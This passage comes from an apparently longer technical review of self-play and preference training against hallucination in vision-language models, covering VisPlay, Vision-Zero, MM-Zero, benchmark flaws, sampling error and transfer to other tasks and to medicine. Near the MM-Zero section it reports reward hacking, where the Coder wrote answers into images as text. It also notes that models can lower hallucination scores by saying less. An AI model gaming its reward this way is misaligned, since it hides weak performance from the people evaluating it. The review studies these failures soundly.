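1. The Questioner writes a group of questions about an image.
2. The Reasoner answers each question several times. The most common answer becomes the pseudo-label, which stands in for a known correct answer. The share of answers that agree with it is the confidence, *c*.
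3. The Questioner receives a reward of $1 - |2c - 1|$, minus a penalty if its questions resemble each other. GRPO trains it on these rewards while the Reasoner stays frozen.
4. The updated Questioner writes new questions, and VisPlay keeps those with a confidence between 0.25 and 0.75.
5. GRPO trains the Reasoner on these questions, with a reward of 1 for each answer that matches the pseudo-label and 0 for any other.

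If five of eight answers agree on the number of boats, the confidence is 0.625. The Questioner's reward is then 0.75 before any penalty, and the question stays in the training set. The reward would be 1 if the answers split evenly and 0 if they were all the same.

The questions became more complicated over three rounds, though not always better. In the first round, the Questioner asked how many lung fields were visible in a chest X-ray. In the second, it scored one side 1 and the other 0 and asked for the difference. In the third, it asked which rib lay about 2.5 cm above the middle of the image, although distances in centimetres depend on the image's size.

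The paper's average scores do not match its individual results, so this table gives averages recalculated from the seven test scores.

| Model | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30.2 | 45.6 | 46.4 | 48.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 40.4 | 44.0 | 41.0 | 49.9 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 52.4 | 50.9 | 53.8 | 51.3 |

The smallest model improved in every round, the 7B Qwen model improved unevenly, and MiMo-VL finished slightly below where it started. However, He et al. report that MiMo-VL improved from 43.56 to 45.69.

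Much of the Qwen models' gain comes from HallusionBench, a yes/no test of hallucination, where the 3B model's score rose from 32.8 to 90.5. Scores on this test seem to depend heavily on how researchers run it, since the untrained MiMo-VL scored 87.2 in this paper and 55.0 in *MM-Zero*.

He and colleagues also ran GRPO on the same image collection with its original questions and labelled answers. On the six tests other than HallusionBench, this labelled training scored 43.7 against VisPlay's 41.9 for the 3B model, and 48.0 against 42.9 for the 7B model. The questions the model wrote itself were useful, but they did not fully replace labelled ones.

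### Vision-Zero: finding the player with the blank image

A game can provide a known answer without anyone labelling the images. *Vision-Zero* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has five copies of a model play a version of the party game "Who Is the Spy?". Four players see the same picture, and the spy sees a blank one. Each player gives two clues about the picture, and the spy must invent plausible clues from what the others have said. The four who saw the picture then vote on who the spy is, or answer "n/a" if they can't tell.

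Clues earn more if they attract fewer votes. Let $v_s$ be the number of votes against the spy, $v_j$ the number against one of the others, and $\bar v$ the average number against those four. With the settings in the experiments, the rewards are

$$r_{\mathrm{spy}} = -0.1\,(v_s - \bar v), \qquad r_j = \frac{0.1}{4}(v_s - \bar v) - 0.1\,(v_j - \bar v)$$

If three votes go to the spy and one to another player, the spy receives −0.275, the wrongly accused player about −0.006 and the other three about 0.094 each, so these rewards add up to zero. Each voter separately receives +1 for identifying the spy, −0.5 for answering "n/a" and −1 for a wrong guess.

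Training alternates between voting and giving clues. When the voters identify the spy at least 90% of the time and rarely answer "n/a", training switches to giving clues, which makes the game harder. It switches back to voting when the voters make too many mistakes or become too uncertain.

Training on the game with 2,000 computer-generated scenes of simple objects raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average score on six mathematics and reasoning tests from 41.1 to 44.3. Training with 1,000 photographs instead raised it to 44.5. Rival models trained on labelled mathematics and reasoning problems averaged at most 42.9. InternVL3-8B's average rose from 34.7 to 36.5. The gains are modest, but the game includes no mathematics instruction and needs no labelled images.

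Alternating between training on clues and training on votes gave a slightly higher final score on LogicVista, a test of logical reasoning, than training on clues alone (by 2 points) or votes alone (by 1 point). Clue training alone levelled off early. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its rewards, which come from the votes and are a poor signal when voters can't tell the players apart.

### MM-Zero: images drawn by code

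MM-Zero gives three roles to copies of the same model. The Proposer describes a picture and writes an easy question with its answer and a hard question without one. The Coder turns the description into code that draws the picture. The Solver then answers both questions several times.

The easy question checks whether the chart matches its description. If the description specifies a bar with a value of 40, the Solver should be able to read 40 from the chart. The hard question has no reference answer, so the Solver trains on its own majority answer, as in VisPlay.

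The Proposer's reward for each picture is the sum of two terms. The first is the share of correct answers to the easy question, capped at 0.5. The second is the smaller of *c* and 1 − *c* for the hard question, where *c* is again the level of agreement. If four of five answers to the easy question are correct and three of five answers to the hard one agree, the reward is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. Further adjustments apply to repetitive proposals and to hard questions that are too easy.

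The average score of Qwen3-VL-8B on ten tests rose from 50.7 to 53.0 in the first round, 54.1 in the third and 54.5 in the fifth. (The last figure is from the paper's table; its text gives 56.6.) The 4B version gained less, which the researchers attribute to its weaker coding. At the start, only about 40% of the 4B version's programs produced a picture, compared with 70% for the larger models.

Two experiments in *MM-Zero* show how such a loop can go wrong. Without the limit on the reward for easy questions, the Coder increasingly wrote the answers into the pictures as text. The average score still rose, but only to 52.3 after three rounds. Without the penalty for too many pictures of one type, the pictures drifted towards a few types that are easy to draw, such as histograms. The average score rose from 50.3 to 51.7 in the first round, then fell to 49.4 by the third. Accuracy on ChartQA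 fell from 76.6% to 68.8%, even though histograms are charts.

### When the majority is wrong

In the boat example, suppose the five answers that agree are wrong and the other three are right. A majority vote still gives the five a reward of 1, so GRPO makes the wrong answer more probable and the correct one less probable. The next vote is then likely to favour the wrong answer by a larger margin.

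VisPlay's confidence filter removes a question from the training set once more than 75% of the Reasoner's answers agree, which partly protects against reinforcing a consistent error. But the filter keeps questions on which the answers vary more, and a narrow majority answer is less likely to be correct.

He and colleagues used another language model, ChatGLM-Flash, to estimate the accuracy of the pseudo-labels for questions about the same 200 images in each round. The estimate fell from 72% in the first round to 65% in the second and 61% in the third. They attribute the fall to harder questions, but the untrained model's accuracy on the three sets of questions fell only from 39% to 36%, so difficulty may not be the whole explanation. The Questioner gets the highest reward when the Reasoner's answers disagree, and ambiguous questions can cause disagreement as easily as hard ones.

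Despite these errors, the Reasoner's accuracy on the third-round questions rose from 36% before training to 45% after three rounds. Answers chosen by vote can be wrong fairly often and still be more accurate than single answers. In the first round, the pseudo-labels were 33 points more accurate than the untrained model's own answers. By the third, they were only about 20 points more accurate than the second-round model's answers, so there was less to learn from them. He and colleagues acknowledge that they have no definitive way to verify the self-generated data, and list error accumulation as a problem for future work.

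Vision-Zero doesn't reward voters for agreeing on the wrong player, because the game records who the spy is. If all four voters accuse the wrong player, all four receive −1. This check covers only the accusation, not whether the clues describe the picture correctly. In MM-Zero, the easy question can reveal that a drawing doesn't match its description, but the hard questions still depend on a vote.

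Vision-SR1 rewards descriptions separately from reasoning, using questions with known answers. A description is rewarded if the model can answer the question correctly from that description alone. Because the correct answer is fixed in advance, it doesn't change when most of the model's answers are wrong. However, a false detail isn't penalised if the question doesn't depend on it.

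## What the hallucination scores measure

Most of the gains described so far are lower scores on CHAIR, Object HalBench or AMBER. These scores count false statements, so a model can lower them by describing pictures more accurately or by saying less about them. Results for the same method also vary widely between papers, and some of the tests are too small to support the conclusions researchers draw from them.

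### Fewer errors or fewer statements

Suppose a photograph shows a person, a dining table, a chair, a bowl and a cup. One model writes "A man sits on a chair at a dining table, with a bowl, a cup and a spoon in front of him." Another writes "A man sits at a dining table."

| | Long caption | Short caption |
|---|---|---|
| Objects mentioned | 6 | 2 |
| False mentions | 1 (the spoon) | 0 |
| Share of mentions that are false | 16.7% | 0% |
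| Counts as a caption with a hallucination | yes | no |
| Objects in the picture that it covers | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The short caption wins on both versions of CHAIR, although a blind person would learn much more from the long one.

The version that counts captions is especially sensitive to length. If each mention has a 5% chance of being false, a caption with ten mentions has a 40% chance of containing a false object, and one with five mentions has a 23% chance. A model could almost halve its score by writing half as much, without becoming more accurate. *THRONE* (2024) adds that this version treats a caption with one false object the same as one with many. In the second round of CSR, for example, the 13B model's share of false mentions fell from 9.0% to 7.8%, but the share of captions with a false object stayed at 36.0%.

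Leaving out the end of a description probably helps even more than this calculation suggests. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites evidence that, as a caption grows, a model relies more on its own text and less on the image.

*MDPO* reports a trade-off between hallucination and coverage on AMBER. After training, the share of Bunny-3B's descriptions that contained a hallucination fell from 64.9% to 37.7%, but the share of objects covered also fell, from 75.6% to 67.4%. Wang and colleagues call the drop in coverage minor given the improvement.

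A rough calculation partly supports them. Bunny's share of false mentions fell from 9.8% to 4.9%. For every 100 objects present, the original model made about 76 true mentions and 8 false ones, and the trained model made about 67 true and 3.5 false. True mentions fell by 11% and false ones by more than half, so the training did not cut both equally. But leaving out the lowest-confidence objects would produce the same pattern even if the model recognised objects no better than before. LLaVA-1.5-7B kept its coverage after the same training, so the loss of true mentions is not inevitable.

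### Scores that take coverage and length into account

For OViP, Liu and colleagues used an F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share of mentions that are true and the share of objects covered. In the example above, the long caption scores 90.9 and the short one 57.1. Liu and colleagues also retested models that other projects had released, all based on LLaVA-1.5-7B.

| Model | Object HalBench, answers with a false object | Object HalBench, F1 (higher is better) | AMBER, objects covered | AMBER, F1 (higher is better) |
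|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 51.4% | 72.4 | 50.0% | 65.0 |
| HA-DPO | 37.2% | 73.8 | 49.4% | 64.9 |
| RLAIF-V | 9.4% | 69.8 | 49.8% | 65.8 |
| OPA-DPO | 6.4% | 63.3 | 45.2% | 61.8 |
| OViP, two passes | 29.5% | 74.2 | 51.6% | 67.1 |

OPA-DPO has the lowest hallucination rate and also the lowest F1 on both tests. In one printed example, its description leaves out a man. Liu and colleagues argue that omission is itself a form of hallucination, because the model in effect treats the object as absent. This stretches the term, since leaving the man out makes no false claim about him, but the omission still matters to someone who relies on the description.

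F1 is also biased towards coverage when coverage is low. LLaVA-1.5 covers only about half of the objects on AMBER, and at that level a one-point change in coverage affects F1 about three and a half times as much as a one-point change in accuracy. If a model stopped mentioning false objects but kept its coverage at 50%, its F1 would rise only from 65.0 to 66.7.

The index that Liu and colleagues use to combine five tests is even more sensitive to such choices. For the 7B model, a method gets two points on each test for matching OViP's result after two passes, so that version of OViP scores 10 by definition. OViP raised the Object HalBench F1 by only 1.8 points, so each F1 point on that test has a large effect on the index. OPA-DPO's total is −5.6, but without Object HalBench it would be about +4.7.

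Listing hallucination scores, caption length and coverage separately is more informative. Li and colleagues gave average caption lengths beside CHAIR scores as early as 2023, and *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) lists both length and coverage.

Another approach is to limit answer length. *Mitigating Object Hallucination via Concentric Causal Attention* (2024) runs CHAIR with limits of 64 and 512 tokens. But a limit does not make the lengths equal, as *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (2026) acknowledges. Its method, which does not involve preference training, cut the average caption from 61.1 to 29.6 words and coverage from 78% to 70%. The method still reduced hallucination when all models had the same limit, but its captions remained shorter than the others. The paper says the most important missing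 control is a comparison with fully matched lengths and human ratings of quality.

CSR reduced hallucination without relying on shorter answers, and it continued to do so when Zhou and colleagues trained the 7B model for two rounds beyond the three in their main results. Over those two rounds, the share of captions with a false object fell from 21.0% to 18.3%, while the average length fell only from 83 to 82.

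### Three results for POVID

Three papers measured the share of captions with an absent object before and after POVID training, all with LLaVA-1.5-7B.

| Paper | Before training | After POVID | Reduction in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| POVID | 66.8% | 31.8% | 35.0 |
| CSR | 48.8% | 35.2% | 13.6 |
| SIMA | 50.8% | 48.4% | 2.4 |

The reported benefit of POVID ranges from large in the first paper to very small in the last, and even the ranking of methods changes. In the POVID paper, Zhou and colleagues report a better (lower) score for POVID (31.8%) than for training on the RLHF-V corrections (44.6%), but in the CSR paper RLHF-V (29.7%) does better than POVID (35.2%). This is odd because, according to the CSR paper, most of its comparison figures come from the POVID paper.

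The choice of images explains little of the 13-point gap between the scores that CSR and SIMA report for POVID. The margin of error is about 4 points for CSR's 500 images and 1.4 points for SIMA's 5,000.

Answer length probably explains why many more of the original model's captions contained a false object in the POVID paper (66.8%) than in the CSR paper (48.8%). The share of mentions that were false was slightly lower in the POVID paper, at 12.7% compared with 14.9%. If errors were independent, these figures would imply about eight mentions per caption in the POVID test and four in the CSR test. Errors tend to cluster, so these estimates are rough, but the POVID captions were very likely longer.

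Differences in prompts can cause this, because asking a model to describe an image "in detail" produces a longer answer than asking it to do so "in brief". SIMA's developers paired their images with five different questions. *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction* (2026) uses a single prompt and 1,000 images, so researchers have still not settled on one procedure.

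The CSR and SIMA papers report about the same score for the original model, so the difference between their POVID results probably comes from the trained model. The papers may have tested different checkpoints (saved versions) of it, or it may be more sensitive than the original to the wording of the question.

Object HalBench results also differ between papers. In *RLAIF-V*, Yu and colleagues report 48.1% for POVID, while the HII-DPO and ViPSy papers report 33.4% and 31.6%. Comparisons between methods are therefore much more reliable when one team has tested all the models in the same way.

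### COCO images in both training and testing

CHAIR, Object HalBench and the most common version of POPE all use COCO photographs. COCO also supplied the images for LLaVA's dialogues, STIC's preference pairs and some of RLAIF-V's.

A model may have trained on the test images. Many researchers take their CHAIR images from COCO's 2014 validation set. In 2017, COCO's organisers moved most of that set into a new training set, which LLaVA's developers used. The original and the preference-trained model share this advantage, so a difference between their scores can still be real. But both may hallucinate more on unfamiliar images than on the test images. Preference training on COCO images may also mainly teach a model to be careful about the kinds of object that COCO labels.

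The labels also contain mistakes. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, rechecked the labels of POPE's COCO images and found that errors were more common in some parts of the test than in others. Correcting these errors noticeably changed the ranking of models. *Mask What Matters* (2026) uses the corrected version, which also drops ambiguous questions.

AMBER has its own images, but it detects hallucinations by looking for words on a fixed list. Liu and colleagues give an example in which it wrongly counted "vehicles" in a description as a hallucination. They found such mistakes grow more common as answers become more varied and informative, which gives short descriptions a further advantage.

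### GPT-4 as the grader

GPT-4 grades models' answers on MMHal-Bench, MM-Vet and LLaVA-Bench. On MMHal-Bench it receives only text, and Liu and colleagues found so many wrong judgements that they switched to GPT-4o, which accepts images.

Published MMHal-Bench scores for LLaVA-1.5-7B before preference training range from 1.86 in the RLAIF-V paper to 2.42 in the POVID paper. This 0.56 gap is at least twice the gain that MDPO, SIMA or POVID achieved on the same model (0.20 to 0.27). Different grader versions may explain part of the gap.

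*Measuring the Measurers* (2024) tested the reliability of six hallucination benchmarks. Benchmarks that ask open questions and use a language model as grader gave slightly less consistent results when repeated. Yes/no tests had a bigger problem. Rephrasing the questions changed the scores considerably, because some models tend to answer yes and others no. Scores on description tests also depended on the prompt.

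Model graders tend to favour long answers, whereas CHAIR favours short ones, so an improvement on both kinds of test is more convincing than an improvement on one. By this standard, OPA-DPO looks better than its F1 suggests. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, which used GPT-4o as the grader, it had the highest scores of any version of LLaVA-1.5-7B on both MMHal-Bench (2.78) and LLaVA-Bench (64.8).

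### Sampling error

If a test has *n* questions and a model hallucinates on a share *p* of them, the standard error of that share is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

MMHal-Bench has 96 questions, so LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate of 57% has a 95% margin of error of about 10 points either way. MDPO lowered this rate to 54%, or about three fewer questions. It lowered Bunny's rate from 58% to 42%, or about 15 fewer questions. The margin of error for the difference between two independent results on this benchmark is about 14 points, so Bunny's improvement is probably real.

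The margin of error is usually smaller when both models in a comparison answer the same questions, as they do here, but calculating that smaller margin requires both models' results for every question. The score from 0 to 6 is also imprecise. If the standard deviation of the grades is 2, the margin of error is 0.4, twice LLaVA's gain from MDPO.

The next table gives the margin for other tests, assuming a rate of 50%, where it is widest.

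| Test | Items | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|---|
| MMHal-Bench | 96 | ±10.0 |
| Human check in RLHF-V and RLAIF-V | 146 | ±8.1 |
| Object HalBench | 300 | ±5.7 |
| CHAIR, as in CSR | 500 | ±4.4 |
| AMBER descriptions | 1,004 | ±3.1 |
| CHAIR, as in SIMA | 5,000 | ±1.4 |

These margins cover only the choice of test items. Training the same model again or using a different grader adds further variation.

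### Saturated tests and their replacements

POPE and Object HalBench are close to saturated, at least for models trained to avoid mentioning objects that aren't in the image. *DASH* (2025) notes that most models now rarely report absent objects on POPE, and that many of the test's labels are wrong. On Object HalBench, HII-DPO and ViPSy both reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate to 4.0%, or 12 answers out of 300, which leaves little room to distinguish between methods.

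A low score on Object HalBench is no longer a good indicator of a model's general ability. GPT-4V scored 13.6%, while the much newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 40.7% in the OPPO comparison, possibly because the Qwen model writes longer descriptions.

Yu and colleagues built RefoMB because they considered the hallucination of common objects "mostly eliminated". It has 120 images with three instructions each, covering eight abilities such as reading text, creative writing and reasoning about relationships. GPT-4V answered six prompts about each image, and GPT-4 merged the answers into a draft description, which people corrected and extended over at least three rounds. The finished descriptions average 706 words, so the grader has far more information than on MMHal-Bench.

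In RefoMB, GPT-4 reads a description of the image and compares a model's answer with GPT-4V's, once for the number of hallucinations and once for overall helpfulness. Yu and colleagues avoided having GPT-4V grade from the image because GPT-4V often misjudged which objects were present and how many there were. People agreed with 96 of 100 RefoMB verdicts, compared with 85 of 100 for MMHal-Bench.

RefoMB judges trustworthiness and overall quality separately, so it can show a trade-off that a hallucination rate would not. After RLAIF-V training, OmniLMM beat GPT-4V on trustworthiness in 58.1% of comparisons but won overall in only 28.3%. These results cover only 99 instructions, so the margin of error is about as wide as on MMHal-Bench. RefoMB's images come from existing benchmarks, including MMHal-Bench.

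*DASH* introduces a harder yes/no test, DASH-B. Its developers searched for images that led three models to report an absent object, then kept only those that also misled two stronger models, Qwen2-72B and Llama 3.2-VL-11B. Two people confirmed that the object was absent. The test covers 70 kinds of object, with 3 to 50 such images for each and an equal number of checked photographs that do contain the object, so a model cannot do well by always answering "no". Because the developers selected images that cause mistakes, the error rate on DASH-B doesn't indicate how often a model hallucinates in ordinary use. Like POPE, DASH-B leaves out the errors of number, position and action that appear in full descriptions.

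## Whether the gains carry over to new tasks and domains

Most preference pairs for vision-language models contain answers about everyday photographs, and most hallucination tests involve describing such photographs. People also use these models to read charts, answer exam questions and interpret X-rays. Gains from preference training might transfer to other tasks, kinds of image, models, or specialist fields such as medicine, but transfer to one of these is only weak evidence of transfer to the others.

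### Other tasks

SIMA is an encouraging example. Wang and colleagues used it to train LLaVA-1.5 on answers about single images, then tested the model on Mementos, a benchmark of image sequences with separate F1 scores for identifying objects and behaviours.

| Training of LLaVA-1.5-7B | Objects | Behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.29% | 23.02% |
| LLaVA-RLHF | 40.53% | 22.71% |
| HA-DPO | 41.07% | 23.58% |
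| POVID | 42.95% | 23.84% |
| DPO with reference answers as the chosen ones | 43.67% | 24.35% |
| SIMA | 46.08% | 26.03% |

The 13B model also improved, from 40.37% to 45.84% for objects and from 24.65% to 27.17% for behaviours. Wang and colleagues attribute the gain for behaviours to a known correlation between identifying objects correctly and working out what they are doing.

SIMA's method of judging answers accounts for only part of the improvement. DPO using reference answers as the chosen responses achieved about two thirds of SIMA's gain for objects and a little under half of its gain for behaviours.

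SIMA also raised the 7B model's scores on all nine general tests in the paper. The largest gain in accuracy was on VizWiz, from 50.0% to 54.4%, but HA-DPO, POVID and the reference-answer version all scored between 53.8% and 54.0%. Since these methods use such different preference signals, their similar gains seem more likely to come from a shared cause, such as the additional training or a difference in how the researchers tested the original model.

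In the OViP paper, Liu and colleagues found that most training to reduce hallucination made LLaVA-1.5-7B worse at other tasks. They tested it on TextVQA, MMStar, RealWorldQA (questions about real-world scenes) and CV-Bench (basic visual skills). They score general ability by adding the four changes in accuracy, so a score of −12 means an average loss of three points per test.

| Training | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B |
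|---|---|---|
| HA-DPO, released model | −11.59 | not tested |
| RLAIF-V, released model | −6.74 | not tested |
| OPA-DPO, released model | −11.82 | −15.25 |
| SFT | −8.07 | −1.24 |
| DPO | −3.86 | +0.12 |
| MDPO | −3.05 | −1.12 |
| OViP, one pass | +0.88 | +0.85 |
| OViP, two passes | −1.01 | +2.02 |

OViP preserved general ability but did not clearly improve it. As a rough guide, if exactly one of two models is right on 15% of MMStar's 1,500 questions, the 95% margin for the difference in their accuracy is about 2 points. For the sum of four tests of that size, it is about 4 points. By this standard, OViP's total changes are indistinguishable from zero, and so are the small losses from DPO and MDPO. The losses of the three released models are too large to dismiss as sampling noise.

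Supervised fine-tuning also causes these losses, and it lowered the 7B model's performance about twice as much as DPO did. OPA-DPO begins with supervised fine-tuning on corrected answers, which might explain part of its drop in performance. The released models also differ in their data and training settings, so the table does not isolate the effect of each method.

A single total doesn't show which test's score fell, and other papers report better results. In its own paper, RLAIF-V raised LLaVA-1.5's MMStar score. In the SIMA comparison, HA-DPO barely changed the TextVQA score, from 58.2 to 58.0, and slightly raised most of the other general scores.

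Results for other methods are also mixed. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Entity-Centric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (2025) introduces EMPO, which raised the LLaVA-Bench score by 14.36% and MME cognition by 1.78% but lowered MME perception by 7.14%. The paper calls this decrease slight and concludes that the model keeps its general understanding. That seems generous, since the training was meant to improve perception, though EMPO still did better than ordinary DPO. OPPO avoided the loss on MMMU that Zou and colleagues found with CHiP. Nam and Jeong report that ViPSy improved results on CV-Bench, whereas earlier methods based on sampled answers left them unchanged or made them worse.

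*When Prompts Override Vision* offers more direct evidence about which tasks benefit. Its training method, HalluVL-DPO, uses several kinds of preference pair, including descriptions, yes/no questions about objects, and questions that assume an object is present. The researchers kept the descriptions and removed each of the other kinds in turn, keeping the total at 20,000 pairs. Results usually worsened most on tests with questions similar to those removed.

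The exception was a set of pairs about attributes. GPT-5 mini created the rejected answers in these pairs by altering details in correct answers, such as changing the colours of the lights on some skyscrapers from blue and white to red and yellow. Removing these pairs lowered results on every benchmark. Removing other pairs that had the same questions but different rejected answers lowered results on fewer benchmarks. The way researchers construct the rejected answer therefore seems to affect transfer, even when the questions stay the same.

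Refusing harmful requests is another task that hallucination data usually leave out, and the main comparisons for SIMA, OViP and HalluVL-DPO do not test it. A model that learns to reject false premises might also refuse more requests, or further fine-tuning might weaken its earlier safety training. *MM-RLHF* reduced unsafe behaviour considerably, but its data included safety questions, so this is not evidence of transfer. A useful test would give a model the same harmful requests before and after training on hallucination pairs alone. It would also include harmless requests, to check whether the model had simply become more likely to refuse.

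### Other kinds of image

STIC made its preference pairs from COCO photographs, and Deng and colleagues examined whether its gains were larger on tests with similar images. They took 1,000 images from COCO and 1,000 from each of four tests, then plotted them with t-SNE, which places similar items close together on a flat map. They describe the overlap in words but give no numerical measure. The gains below are for LLaVA-1.6-7B.

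| Test | Overlap with COCO | Gain when describing the image first | Gain when answering directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | substantial | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| TextVQA | substantial | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| MathVista | limited | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| ChartQA | minimal | 5.1 | 2.9 |

Deng and colleagues see a general trend, with ChartQA as an outlier. They suggest that STIC improved the model's general understanding of images, which also helped with charts. This may be true, but it makes the theory hard to disprove, because a large gain on similar images would count as evidence that similarity matters, and a large gain on dissimilar images would count as evidence of better general understanding.

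Four tests are too few to show much. If the table's order is taken as a ranking by overlap, its rank correlation with the gains in the third column is 0.4, where 1 would be a perfect match. Of the 24 possible orders, 9 would do at least as well. Even a perfect match would occur by chance once in 24 times. With direct answers, the correlation rises to 0.8, which 4 of the 24 orders would equal or beat.

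The four tests differ in their questions and difficulty as well as their images. STIC uses the COCO pairs only in its first stage, which contributed 1.1 of the 6.4 points gained on ScienceQA. The older LLaVA-1.5 gained only 0.3 points on ChartQA, but it could answer only 6.3% of the questions, so better image descriptions might not have helped.

A better experiment is to change the training images and keep the tests the same. Deng and colleagues did this by replacing the 6,000 COCO photographs with 6,000 images from Vision-Flan, which covers 191 visual tasks.

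| Training images for LLaVA-1.6-7B | LLaVA-Bench | MM-Vet | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No STIC training | 77.3 | 42.2 | 63.7 |
| COCO | 79.2 | 45.0 | 67.8 |
| Vision-Flan | 81.9 | 45.1 | 68.3 |

Training on more varied images did no harm, but the evidence that it helped comes almost entirely from LLaVA-Bench, which has 60 questions about 24 images. Scores there for conversation and complex reasoning rose, while the score for detailed description fell from 79.5 to 77.9. The comparison leaves out ChartQA and MathVista, where more varied training images should have made the most difference.

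Stable Diffusion 3 generated all of HalluVL-DPO's training images. After training, the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions of COCO photographs that mentioned an absent object fell from 53.0% to 14.8%, so training on generated images can help with real photographs. Going from generated images to photographs is a smaller change than going from photographs to charts, because the generated images were made from captions of ordinary web images.

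### Other models

A method can work on several models even if its preference data doesn't transfer between them, because each model may need pairs made from its own answers. For example, Nam and Jeong applied ViPSy to several models and had each one write its own answers. The average error rate fell by 12.3% for mPLUG-Owl3-7B and 24.5% for Kimi-VL-A3B. These reductions are similar to those for other newer models but much smaller than the 85% reduction for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

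*When Prompts Override Vision* also tests whether preference data made from one model's answers can be used to train another. LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B were each trained on pairs made from their own answers, and the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B was trained on the pairs from Qwen2-VL.

The paper also introduces HalluScope, a benchmark designed to separate causes of hallucination, such as poor perception and misleading questions. Each photograph has one yes/no question about an object that is present, one about an unrelated absent object, and one about an absent object that would suit the scene. A fourth question is worded as if that last object were present. For a baseball scene without a baseball cap, the question is which logo appears on the batter's cap, and a good answer is that there is no cap.

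The results below are for a version of HalluVL-DPO that gives more weight to pairs whose answers differ more clearly in meaning. Each cell shows the result before and after training.

| Test | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalluScope, false premises rejected | 5.9% → 84.7% | 58.0% → 82.8% | 64.4% → 75.3% |
| HalluScope, present objects recognised | 94.9% → 84.3% | 93.3% → 92.0% | 94.1% → 93.9% |
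| CHAIR, captions with an absent object | 53.0% → 14.8% | 37.8% → 19.4% | 28.6% → 24.9% |
| MME perception | 1493 → 1315 | 1702 → 1691 | 1704 → 1716 |
| ScienceQA | 65.5 → 63.0 | 81.1 → 81.4 | 85.6 → 85.3 |
| MM-Vet | 38.0 → 35.6 | 64.6 → 66.9 | 72.4 → 72.7 |

Preference pairs written by Qwen2-VL clearly helped Qwen2.5-VL without harming its general ability. Qwen2.5-VL gained less than Qwen2-VL had, either because the pairs came from another model or because the newer model had fewer faults to correct. Training Qwen2.5-VL on its own pairs would help separate these explanations, but the published comparison does not include that test.

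The researchers also swapped the data between the two older models. Qwen2-VL rejected 58% of false premises before training, 72% after training on LLaVA's pairs, and about 83% after training on its own. Qwen2-VL's pairs also made LLaVA better at rejecting false premises, but worse at recognising objects. Pairs therefore seem to work best on the model that generated them, though they are still of some use to others.

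Of the three models, only LLaVA showed a noticeable fall in general ability. The researchers suggest that a weak model produces less reliable preference pairs, and that fine-tuning disrupts strong models less easily. The published swap covers only HalluScope, but adding general tests could help to decide between these explanations. If LLaVA's pairs also damaged Qwen2-VL's general ability, the data would be the likely cause.

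Part of the improvement comes from models rejecting more premises in general, including true ones. On CP-Bench, which includes both true and false premises, LLaVA originally accepted every true premise and rejected only 0.5% of the false ones. After training, it rejected 73.5% of the false premises but accepted only 72.4% of the true ones. Qwen2.5-VL had a smaller loss on true premises relative to its gain on false ones. Its rejection of false premises rose from 28.8% to 52.4%, while its acceptance of true premises fell from 81.8% to 75.9%.

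Developers can also get models to reject false premises at a similar rate by other means. Without HalluVL-DPO, Qwen3-VL rejected 81.6% of the false premises in HalluScope, almost as many as Qwen2-VL did after HalluVL-DPO training. The researchers left Qwen3-VL out of their main comparison because its developers had already given it much heavier post-training, which would make it hard to isolate the effect of HalluVL-DPO.

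### Medicine

Medical images show different things from everyday photographs, and mistakes that are minor in a photograph, such as confusing left with right, can be dangerous in a scan. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision–Language Models*, compared nine versions of DPO on two 7B medical models, LLaVA-Med and HuatuoGPT-Vision. All the training data were medical, so the study tests whether the methods work in medicine, not whether training on everyday photographs helps there.

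Five of the nine versions vary only the answer. In two of them, GPT-4o adds errors to a correct answer, and in another two, the model writes the rejected answer from a noisy image. One version in each pair also has a loss term that makes the correct answer more probable. The fifth, IRPO, ranks 20 of the model's own answers by how closely their wording matches a reference. Two other versions vary only the image, adding noise either to the whole image or only to the medically important region. The last two, MDPO and a medical method called MMedPO, vary both the answer and the image.

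Kim and colleagues took 10,000 instructions from each model's original training data. As a control, they also ran supervised fine-tuning on the same instructions. They tested the models on short questions about scans and tissue samples, captions for 164 medical images, and reports for 1,031 chest X-rays. For captions and reports, a language model split the reference text into single statements. Completeness is the share of these statements that the model's answer supports, and contradiction is the share that it contradicts.

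| Training of LLaVA-Med | Questions, accuracy | Captions, completeness | Captions, contradiction | Reports, completeness | Reports, contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 9.1% | 19.6% | 15.8% | 11.9% |
| SFT | 41.0% | 9.7% | 20.4% | 11.0% | 13.6% |
| DPO, errors added by GPT-4o | 41.3% | 12.2% | 13.9% | 11.0% | 12.4% |
| IRPO | 39.0% | 9.1% | 19.8% | 18.3% | 12.0% |
| Noise added to the whole image | 40.0% | 8.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% | 12.8% |
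| MDPO | 41.9% | 10.4% | 20.6% | 12.8% | 12.0% |
| MMedPO | 40.1% | 11.4% | 12.8% | 10.8% | 12.7% |

Every version of DPO improved answers to short questions, but supervised fine-tuning did about as well as most of them. No version was best at everything. The version that used GPT-4o's errors made captions more complete but reports less complete. The version that added noise to the whole image halved the contradictions in captions but made the captions less complete, so the model may have avoided mistakes partly by saying less.

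The ranking also changed with the model. MDPO was the second-best version on questions for LLaVA-Med but among the worst for HuatuoGPT-Vision, where its accuracy was 50.9%, against 51.9% for supervised fine-tuning. Kim and colleagues note that many differences in captions and reports are no larger than the variation between runs, and conclude that much of the apparent benefit of DPO may come from additional training.

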